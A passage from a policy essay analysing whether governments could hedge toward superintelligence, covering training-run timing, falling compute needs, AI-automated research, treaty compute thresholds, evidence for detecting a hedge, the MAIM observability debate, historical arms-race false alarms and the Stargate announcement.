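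No sensible government would start a 500-year run, or even a 20-year one, because better training methods keep reducing C. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a run that takes 20 years today would take 72 days on the same chips after a wait of a little over four years. At the fast end, the wait would be about 14 months. These rates come from capabilities that developers had already reached, and they may not apply to one that doesn't yet exist. If they do, a state could shorten its dash substantially just by keeping its chips and reading the research.

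A state might not need to train a new model from scratch, either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that much of the danger will probably come from post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, or from inference on existing models, and that the size of the first long run is only sometimes a proxy for risk. The formula can therefore overestimate the length of the dash as well as underestimate it. It gives the time needed for a run of a given size, not a date for superintelligence.

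### Combining several sites into one run

The n in the formula is the number of chips that can work on the same run, which may be much smaller than the number in the country. Whether a state can combine data centers hundreds of miles apart depends on its chips, the links between the sites and, to a lesser extent, its power supply.

The links are usually the hardest part. Developers often divide a training run by giving each group of chips a copy of the model and a different batch of examples. After each batch, the groups combine their updates, each of which can be about as large as the model. Barnett puts the size of the top openly available models at around 1 terabyte, which would take 80 seconds to send over a link carrying 100 gigabits per second. If the sites had to exchange an update every few seconds, chips would spend nearly all their time waiting, and u in the formula would fall close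 to zero.

Engineers can get around this with much faster links, by compressing the updates, or by letting each site train alone for a while. With one exchange an hour, an 80-second delay takes up only about 2 percent of the time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the same number of FLOP may produce a weaker model.

The chips at each site also need enough memory for their part of the work, and the sites need to finish at about the same time. A site with older chips will hold up the others unless it gets smaller batches. Chips from different manufacturers need software that runs on all of them and produces compatible results. Every site must have enough power to run at full load for months, and the rest must be able to carry on if one drops out.

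Some parts of AI development avoid most of these problems. Thousands of copies of a model can attempt practice problems at separate sites and send back only their answers, which are far smaller than the model. The more a dash relied on this kind of work, the less it would matter that a country's data centers were far apart.

Barnett discusses distributed training mainly as a way for a state to cheat by training a dangerous model across many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, although a competent adversary might disguise them. A state dashing openly for superintelligence across its own sites wouldn't need to hide its training.

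### Compute has no significant quantity

Analysts who estimate nuclear breakout have a fixed target because the IAEA has set figures, which it calls "significant quantities," for the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed for a first bomb. No agency has defined an equivalent amount of compute for superintelligence.

A comparable figure for compute would be difficult to define. The amount of uranium in a simple bomb depends on physics and on a design that hasn't needed to change, so a figure adopted decades ago is still useful. A figure for compute would go out of date within a year if the estimates Barnett cites are right. Compute is also a rate of work rather than a stock of material, so half the chips can finish the same run in twice the time, while half the necessary uranium isn't enough for a bomb. The chips can also be reused for the next run, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium.

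Neither uranium nor chips are sufficient alone. A country with enough uranium still needs to design a warhead, but several countries had done that by the 1960s, and physicists understand why the designs work. A country with enough chips for superintelligence, however many that is, would still need algorithms that nobody has found, suitable data, and people who could make progress on both. Without these, it could have ten times the necessary hardware and still train only mediocre models. Barnett observes that fairly few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and that a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them into a secret program unnoticed.

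A government that stole a rival's finished model, however, could skip most of the dash with hardly any compute of its own. Barnett notes that a model requiring 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. Chip counts are therefore some guide to who could build superintelligence first, but a much weaker guide to who could have it soon afterward.

### Could AI do the missing research?

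The third step is the least certain. Extra chips may help only a little if people have to find the missing algorithms, but if AI systems can find them, a country with enough chips could run an enormous number of AI researchers. Laboratories have begun to measure how close AI systems are to doing this work.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they deserve some caution, but the change is still strikingly fast.

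OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has built an "automated research intern." The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

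None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI research is going. A lab could have AI write all its code and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to close that gap by examining whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. A dash with existing hardware would require such acceleration if it depended on explosive progress in software.

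Their model begins with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can reach the same capability with less training compute. Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They make the next discovery easier or harder to find (usually harder, as the easy ideas run out), and they produce more capable models, which help with the search. Cunningham and colleagues express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Progress accelerates on its own if:

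(effect of past discoveries on research) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that the first term is 0.4 and that a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes models 0.5 percent more capable. Each 1 percent gain in capability would then have to speed up research by more than 1.2 percent for the total to exceed 1. If the total is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If it is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

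They then estimate where AI stands, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9 percent since companies launched coding agents. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point multiplies research productivity by about 2.4, while 15 percent multiplies it by about 4.

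Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, but appear to be strengthening. They call their calculation back-of-the-envelope and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. They also warn that an acceleration might not continue once it had begun. Research could run short of good data, human judgment about what to try next, or chips for experiments. Most past progress in algorithms came while compute was growing rapidly, so it is hard to know how much would have happened without that growth.

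The lab figures and this estimate are compatible. AI can take over a rapidly growing share of research tasks before the whole process accelerates on its own, because the remaining tasks limit the overall pace. The 15 percent threshold is useful evidence about a national dash, but it doesn't settle whether one would reach superintelligence. A state could buy more chips during its dash, and the speed condition allows it a few years, so steady progress might be enough. Self-sustaining acceleration might also stall well short of superintelligence.

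Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Scher and colleagues think the resulting feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months to a few years. If they are right, a state that already had an automated AI researcher and enough chips to run it at scale would probably meet the speed condition. A state without one would have to build it first, and nobody can say with much confidence how long that would take.

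### Catching up with a paused rival

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives the most precise published figures on how compute shortens a secret advance, but readers can easily mistake them for estimates of a dash to superintelligence.

The follower in Gan's model starts the pause six months behind the leader. If it breaks the agreement while the leader stays paused, it advances by doing its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. Suppose for simplicity that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, that the gap in capability is G, and that learning from the leader closes a share δ of whatever gap remains each month. The follower catches up after:

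T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The logarithm appears because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. At first, learning from the leader provides 81 percent of the follower's progress, but closing the last of the gap depends on the follower's own research.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. G stays the same because neither is advancing, but a grows because the follower would have more compute for research if it cheated. So T falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over two years in Gan's full calculation, which also allows a to grow while the follower catches up.

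That result assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the countries do, that research capacity doubles only once a year because of diminishing returns, and that AI can already automate machine learning engineering when the pause begins. Gan fitted the model to match a starting figure of 12 months, taken from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, so only the fall to 5.74 months is a result of the model.

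The fall in catch-up time doesn't depend on a precise forecast of how fast AI will improve. When Gan doubled the time AI takes to go from automating engineering to surpassing all human scientists, the catch-up time after two years changed only slightly, to 5.80 months. The balance between the countries matters far more. If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader but learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause and in 1.22 months two years later.

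But catching up means reaching the point where the leader stopped, which is well short of superintelligence. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out a 36-month pause. The leader then restarts and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

In a less prominent result, Gan comes closer to measuring a dash. He considers two equal countries that both stop when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and estimates how long a secret program would need to get from there to AI that surpasses all human scientists. At full speed, this would take 18 months from the start of the pause, 11.24 months after a year of compute growth, and 6.52 months after two years. If a hedge toward superintelligence is possible, the state would probably stop at a capable but limited system and add chips, getting closer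 to superintelligence every month without training anything new.

The 18-month figure is a scenario, not a measurement, and forecasts of this stretch vary widely. The AI Futures Project's published forecasts, as Gan reports them, have medians from 9 to 18 months. Their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, and each forecaster gives about a one-in-ten chance that it takes longer than their own figure. A hedging state would rely on an option that might take six months or most of a generation to use.

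### What treaty proposals mean by breakout

People who draft possible AI agreements have to do so before this uncertainty is resolved. They generally pick an activity to prohibit, then ask how quickly a state could carry it out.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes several kinds of breakout time, including how long a country would need to make advanced AI chips in secret and how long it would need to build a hidden data center. It asks, for example, how long China or North Korea would take to produce a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100, starting from different supply chains. The agenda suggests lengthening breakout time by measures as drastic as dismantling parts of the chip supply chain, but leaves open how long it would need to be.

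Most proposals set their limits by training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the proposals, describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous and finds that treaty proposals generally favor lower thresholds than existing laws do. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

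The formula for the length of a run shows why the limits on training and chips go together. At the speed and rate of use in the earlier example, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the prohibited one. The 200,000-chip cluster would pass the prohibited threshold in three and a half hours. By this standard, any country with a large AI data center is a few hours from breakout, even though it may be many years from superintelligence.

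Scher and colleagues would accept that mismatch. They write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they choose a cautious figure because they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. Their limit would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Such caution may be sensible in a treaty, but the limit is a poor way to identify a hedge because it would put nearly every country with a serious AI industry on the threshold.

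In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that an agreement must control compute wherever there is enough of it to break the agreement. Governments would have to stop anyone from acquiring uncontrolled chips, find the uncontrolled chips that already exist, and keep controlled chips from leaving the system. As the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more countries and companies will have enough to break the agreement, and enforcement will become harder.

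The prospect of a treaty could encourage something much like hedging. Barnett warns that states expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand to keep AI capabilities out of inspectors' reach. A government that did this would be deliberately preserving an option. Whether the chips would put superintelligence within its reach would still depend on the algorithms it had when the ban began.

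### Is it possible to stop short?

A stockpile of chips loses its value much faster than Iran's enriched uranium, which remained a threat while it sat in a tunnel. Chips wear out, and newer ones do the same work faster and with less electricity. If the leading countries' compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a state that stopped buying chips when it was level with a leading rival would have one-sixteenth of that rival's compute two years later. To keep the option of a short dash to superintelligence, it would have to keep buying chips at roughly the same rate as a country that was racing.

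Despite that expense, a state could still exercise restraint by forbidding the largest training runs while it kept building data centers and used them for inference. But a fixed limit on training would become less strict over time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, then after three years a developer that stayed under the limit could achieve what once took 27 times as much compute. For this reason, Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research itself to hold progress back for more than a few months.

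The state would also have to restrain its companies, which train more capable models because customers will pay for them. A government can hold back its own weapons scientists by not ordering the work, but it would have to order private AI developers to hold back, and enforce that order against firms spending enormous sums to move ahead. If it acted alone, it might not be able to hold back for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

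It also isn't obvious where the state should stop. Pruet and colleagues distinguish a world in which AI improves gradually as resources grow from one in which it improves abruptly. Mazarr expects something close to gradual improvement, which offers no clear place to stop. If improvement is abrupt, a state might believe it was safely short of superintelligence and then reach it with its next training run.

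The most plausible stopping point involves AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a stage at which AI could improve AI as well as human researchers do, at the same cost, from a stage at which developers let it. A state could in theory stop at the first stage, keeping its automated research staff away from AI research. That is about as close as it could get to having all the components of a bomb and leaving them unassembled. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, use AI for AI research as soon as it is useful, and they publish the results as a sign of progress.

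A coordinated pause would make restraint easier. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence to 2040. As Gan summarizes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 once AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers throughout. Both governments would visibly be declining to take a step they could take, which no one can show about an ordinary compute program. But they would pause planning to restart on a set date, so Plan A is closer to a scheduled pursuit of superintelligence than to a hedge.

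Even so, it would give both countries what a hedger wants. The post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's authors, calls the compute built during a slowdown "dry tinder" because it would make a race faster and more dangerous if the agreement failed. The author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

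As an odd remedy, the plan would have the United States build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither could defend them if the deal collapsed, so each would destroy its chips before the other could seize them. According to the plan, both countries would accept this if they could keep smaller agreed stocks of compute elsewhere. That seems very unlikely, but the plan correctly identifies the problem, which is that two states that stop training while their compute keeps growing give up very little of their ability to dash to superintelligence.

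Restraint is therefore possible, but only if a government limits training and research and its companies obey those limits. Without them, a country moves toward superintelligence as fast as its companies can manage, so its government can't claim to be holding back.

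## How a deliberate hedge could be told from ordinary investment

A government hedging toward superintelligence would want many AI chips, but so would one that wanted construction jobs, distrusted its foreign suppliers, or had companies with many customers. The size of a program is therefore weak evidence of its purpose. Better evidence would be spending on things that a hedging government would pay for and the others wouldn't.

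### Four other reasons to build

The simplest alternative to a hedge is that companies expect to make money. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Companies that believed this would build very large data centers without encouragement from military planners. If customer demand is driving the construction, companies should buy chips suited to serving users and cancel orders when sales disappoint. A hedging state would pay to keep its chips through a slump, so a collapse in demand for AI would reveal more about governments' motives than a boom does.

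Officials may also want to help an industry or a region. They would then spread money across many districts, favor local suppliers, and count success in jobs and factories. A government hedging toward superintelligence needs chips that can work together on one training run, which favors a few big sites with fast connections. Governments with either goal would like to buy chips made at home, so that preference doesn't show which goal they have.

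A country that fears losing access to foreign AI would build enough compute to keep its hospitals, banks and ministries running. It would mostly need that compute to run existing models. If its supplier guaranteed access and the country trusted the guarantee, it should slow down. A country hedging toward superintelligence would keep building, because guaranteed access to somebody else's AI wouldn't give it the option of developing its own.

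The last alternative is that the state is openly pursuing superintelligence, in which case it would train the largest models it could and use AI to do AI research as soon as possible. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that most frontier AI companies are planning for fully automated AI research. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage." A hedging government would instead have an order or rule keeping training runs well below what its chips allowed.

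These motives often mix. A finance minister may approve a data center for the jobs while the defense minister approves it to keep open the option of pursuing superintelligence, and the program could still meet the purpose condition. The analyst's task is to look for features of the program that the ordinary motives don't explain.

### How much a large program proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country is hedging, and then learns that it is building data centers on an enormous scale. A hedger would do this with probability 0.9. A country with any other motive would do it with probability 0.8, because the other motives call for large data centers too. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The new estimate is:

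(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22 percent

The build-out might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it has moved the estimate by two percentage points.

Now suppose the analyst learns only that the government has rehearsed a plan to requisition privately owned chips. A hedger would do this with probability 0.5, and any other country with probability 0.05:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71 percent

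The rehearsal might involve a few dozen officials and cost almost nothing. It is much stronger evidence of a hedge than huge scale is, because a government that is hedging is ten times as likely as any other to hold a rehearsal, but only 1.125 times as likely to build on a huge scale. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, seeing both puts the probability of a hedge at about 74 percent, barely more than the rehearsal alone does.

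Finding no rehearsal is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the analyst is to notice one. If the analyst would certainly notice a rehearsal, finding none lowers the estimate from 20 percent to about 12. If the analyst would notice only 40 percent of rehearsals, the estimate falls to about 17.

The example's "any other motive" also includes open pursuit of superintelligence, and a state in open pursuit might rehearse a requisition too. Suppose that open pursuit accounts for 10 of the original 80 percentage points, and that a pursuing state is as likely as a hedger to hold the rehearsal. After a rehearsal is observed, the probabilities are about 54 percent for hedging, 27 percent for pursuit, and 19 percent for everything else. The rehearsal is good evidence that the government takes a dash seriously, but showing that it is holding back requires evidence of restraint.

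### Technical signs

*The Nature of Nuclear Hedging* (Bowen, Esfandiary and Moran, 2016) uses technical, narrative and diplomatic evidence to identify hedging. Analysts can adapt this approach to national compute programs, but the technical signs have to be different, because no chip is as hard to explain as civilian as uranium enriched to 60 percent.

The closest equivalent to excess enrichment is computing capacity that no civil user needs. Outsiders can estimate a site's power supply and tell from its waste heat whether it is running, but they can't see what it is running or for whom. Chips may also sit idle for innocent reasons, such as officials overestimating demand or a subsidy rewarding companies for building data centers whether or not anyone used them. A government that was hedging competently wouldn't leave its chips idle, since it could rent them out until it needed them. The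 share of capacity in use is therefore only weak evidence for or against a hedge.

A government can have ordinary reasons to hold computing capacity in reserve for a surge, although a deliberate reserve looks more suspicious than other investment. The US National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a network of government, university and company computers that officials could call on in a national crisis. It compared the reserve to the merchant ships that the US military can use in wartime. The idea came from the early months of COVID-19, when supercomputer owners pooled their machines for research on the virus. This delayed other research that needed those machines, so the council recommended paying for 20 percent extra capacity in normal times.

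The council's plan also called for at least one rehearsal a year to test the software and the connections between sites, and to introduce the people who run the computers to the epidemiologists and hurricane modelers who would use them. An outsider who knew only that the US government was reserving computing capacity and practicing how to pool it might well have suspected a hedge.

The details of such an exercise would help to tell the two apart. Researchers using the council's reserve would have submitted proposals and publicly released their data and code. A rehearsal for a dash would run one enormous training job across many sites at once, under a single authority, and its organizers would be unlikely to publish the results. Scale would also help, since the COVID-19 group had 43 members and just over 600 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), very roughly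 that of 600 modern AI chips. An exercise involving many private companies would probably leak, but one confined to state-owned sites might not.

The council's plan also affects the Bayesian example. If governments often rehearse emergency computing for ordinary reasons, and the analyst can't tell one kind of exercise from another, the chance of seeing an exercise when there is no hedge might be 0.25 instead of 0.05. The probability of a hedge would then fall from 71 percent to about 33 percent.

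Legal power over private chips is the easiest sign to observe, because most governments publish their laws. The relevant US law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. The president must first find that the material in question is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

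This would let a president go to the front of the queue for computing, but not take the chips. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, points out. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would further limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

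The Defense Production Act is almost no evidence of a hedge toward superintelligence, because presidents have used it for so many other purposes. They have used it for everything from missile production to baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* describes a plan to spend $150 million under it on gasoline and diesel production. A government might also want power over AI companies so that it can stop them. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that President Trump considers the Act and other existing laws sufficient to rein in AI threats, though experts warn that nobody has tested them on the most advanced models. The Act is due to expire in December. A new law for AI chips that listed which clusters the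 state would take, and in what order, would be far stronger evidence than a general power from the Korean War.

Budgets, guards and a site's location may reveal military control, although a secret program could hide its budget and disguise the guards and location. Armed forces have ordinary reasons to run their own data centers, since they can't put classified intelligence on a commercial cloud. Military control is stronger evidence of a hedge when it extends to chips the military doesn't use day to day. If officers had standing authority over a commercial cluster, with engineers cleared to take it over at short notice, civilian explanations would look weak.

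One of these signs alone would rarely justify much confidence that a country is hedging. Several together could, if they were consistent with preparing for a large training run and no ordinary motive explained the combination. But an analyst shouldn't treat the signs as independent evidence, because they may have the same innocent explanation. A well-organized disaster agency, for example, might account for a reserve, an annual exercise and emergency powers over computers.

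### What leaders say and what they bargain over

The second kind of evidence is how leaders justify the program at home. Public statements about AI programs are less reliable evidence than those about nuclear programs, because politicians exaggerate AI programs to impress voters and investors. A minister who promises to lead the world in superintelligence may know nothing about it. Documents written for the people who have to spend the money, such as budget requests and the technical requirements in a tender, are more useful. If a program's public purpose was regional jobs but the tender required every site to be able to join a single training run, the mismatch would need explaining. The explanation might be innocent, for example that engineers had copied the specifications from a commercial AI lab.

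Outsiders can read published tenders, and journalists and opposition politicians can ask about them. They are much less likely to see internal memos, where a hedge would be clearest. A free press will uncover more embarrassing documents, so an open country may look guiltier than a closed one with the same intentions.

Serious negotiations over AI limits, if they ever happened, could reveal more, because states with different motives would protect different things. A hedger could accept a cap on training runs, since it isn't planning a large one yet, but it would fight a cap on chips. A state openly pursuing superintelligence would fight the cap on training runs. A state that wanted insurance would trade concessions for a reliable supply of compute. A government mainly looking after its companies would object to whichever cap hurt their business most, or to both.

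None of these positions would be conclusive. A government may resist limits on chips because it wants to sell more cloud services, and any government may refuse inspections to protect trade secrets. But bargaining is better evidence than speeches, because a state has to give something up to get what it wants.

### Denial without a treaty

A government is about equally likely to deny seeking superintelligence whether it is hedging or has only ever thought about cloud services, so a denial shouldn't change the estimated probability that it is hedging.

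Outsiders could test Iran's denials against its promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its concealment of the Natanz plant became evidence. No treaty forbids superintelligence or provides for inspections, so a government that hides a data center breaks no international rule on AI. It may be hiding the data center from commercial competitors or from local people who object to the noise.

A treaty wouldn't be enough by itself either. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed them. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, recounts that Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention anyway. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The Convention banned the weapons but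 created no inspectorate that could have confirmed the United States had given them up.

A government might persuade a rival that it isn't hedging by doing something that would set a hedger back. It could cap its companies' training runs by law and let foreigners check the records, or let them verify where its chips are. For people who prefer a sabotage standoff to a race, Delaney's policy options include leaving AI projects short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that other countries can see into them. This would make a secret dash to superintelligence harder, but also make a finished model easier to steal.

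### Does intent matter to a rival?

A military planner could object that the distinction doesn't matter, because intentions can change well within the years it takes to build a data center. If a neighboring country has enough chips for a dash toward superintelligence, a prudent planner should prepare for one, whatever the country's reasons for buying them.

Some of the nuclear literature supports this view. In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, Acton (2009) criticized the IAEA for attaching importance to states' intentions, which its inspectors don't and can't assess. He argued that this turns disputes over enforcement into irresolvable arguments about ambiguous activities and makes decisive action less likely. On this view, it would be better to judge what states do.

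The objection is right that a rival can't plan on good intentions alone. But Acton was writing about a field with rules. Inspectors can judge conduct without knowing intent only if someone has defined which conduct is unacceptable, and nobody has done that for compute. Without such rules, a planner who looks only at capacity has to treat every country with a big cloud industry as a threat, including several allies.

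Intent also affects capacity, because a government that has written the orders, connected its sites and practiced taking over the chips can start a dash sooner than one with the same hardware and no plan. Evidence of preparation therefore matters even to a planner who cares only about what a neighboring country could do next month.

A country's motive for building compute affects how other governments can respond. A country that fears losing its foreign supply may stop building if it gets a dependable one. A country hedging against a rival's superintelligence would want assurance about the rival. Neither offer would do much to change the plans of a company with paying customers. A government that ignores motives will end up threatening countries it could have reassured.

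Abraham and colleagues describe the danger as a security dilemma, in which a country makes itself safer in ways that frighten others, especially when nobody can distinguish offensive from defensive capabilities. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* says, "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression." In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between a baseline approach to artificial general intelligence and an accelerated one, without knowing what the other has chosen. If both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks of hurrying, both are likely to accelerate. The model doesn't include hedging as a choice, and a frightened government might not consider it either.

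### The observability problem

Jason Ross Arnold has made the fullest published argument that governments couldn't see what they would need to see. He was criticizing MAIM, the regime of threatened sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, but his argument applies equally to anyone trying to spot a hedge. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he identifies four difficulties:

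- Chips, data centers and total compute are unreliable guides to progress. New algorithms, architectures or ways of learning from data may matter as much, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its US competitors.
- Progress may come in bursts that are over before a rival has understood them.
- Many laboratories, often with several sites each, are doing the work, and intelligence agencies would have to watch all of them.
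- Spying on a rival's AI projects is itself provocative, because a spy who can monitor progress can also steal it.

Arnold's example of a false alarm closely fits national compute programs. In it, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, but the United States concludes that China is surging ahead and begins sabotage. In his example of a missed alarm, American spies overlook a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

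*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, also criticizes the proposal's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* expresses doubt that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in September 2025. (Hendrycks is also editor-in-chief of the magazine that published Arnold's critique.) They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute this to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM would help because it would give states a reason to accept inspections and to tell one another what they won't tolerate. The red line they name is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human involvement.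 They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave rivals time to act.

The reply is a fair defense of MAIM. States would spy on one another's AI projects whether or not anyone had named the practice. But the reply helps less with identifying a hedge, since a hedging state would deliberately stop short of Hendrycks and Khoja's red line. It could have all the chips, connections and emergency powers without crossing that line, as long as it had not automated its AI research. Drawing the line there may be sensible, because it spares ordinary data centers from sabotage, but rivals might get their first clear warning only after the dash had begun.

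They also suggest that a state that hardened its AI projects against attack and refused to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. That inference seems hasty, because a country that had just heard its rivals discuss bombing data centers would have an obvious reason to protect its own.

### Two rivals who weren't racing

Governments have made Arnold's first kind of mistake before, at great expense. *Are you really in a race?* describes two cases, drawing mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and Daniel Ellsberg's memoir of nuclear planning.

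In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. Szilard and many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project believed they were racing Hitler. They had good reason to believe this, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom and Germany had a uranium project with Werner Heisenberg as its principal scientist.

But in June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers. The first controlled nuclear chain reaction took place in Chicago six months later. Annual American spending on the bomb later peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan that August.

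The essay suggests that the mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. That is speculative, and it would have been reckless in 1939 to assume that Hitler wasn't trying to build a bomb. The scientists correctly judged that Germany had the talent to attempt one, but they misjudged what its leaders would decide. Reliable news of the June 1942 decision would have been very useful, and they could not have learned of it by counting German physicists.

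The second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik. The Gaither Report warned President Eisenhower of a "missile gap." By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA were predicting several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to survive a surprise attack.

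A secret 1961 estimate put the Soviet arsenal at four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had lied when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The essay estimates that the false alarm brought the American missile build-up forward by around five years. It also suggests that Washington may have humiliated Khrushchev by revealing what it knew in a speech during a Soviet Party congress, and that this may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later, which is plausible but hard to prove.

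Ellsberg valued the count of four missiles mainly as evidence of Soviet restraint. The Soviets could have built many more in the three years after their first test, the only period when a surprise attack might have disarmed the United States, but they chose not to. He concluded that his colleagues' assumption of a Soviet plan for world conquest had nearly collapsed. Similar evidence of restraint would distinguish a hedge from a race to superintelligence, but it would be harder to get. American intelligence could count missiles, whereas an analyst of compute would have to know which training runs a country had declined to start, and that information is inside the data centers.

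Governments have also made the opposite mistake. American estimates put the first Soviet atomic bomb a decade away, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after the war. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped it a great deal.

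## Stargate and United States policy

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced the "Stargate Project", a $500 billion private investment, at the White House. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle were with him (Nolan, 2025, *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*).

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, beginning with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank Group's copy of the statement, also titled *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), lists the first equity funders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. Wooden (2025) reported in *Tech heavyweights to invest $500 billion in new US AI mega-project* that SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility,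 with Masayoshi Son as chairman. The only initial funder with a government behind it was MGX, a foreign investment company backed by Abu Dhabi.

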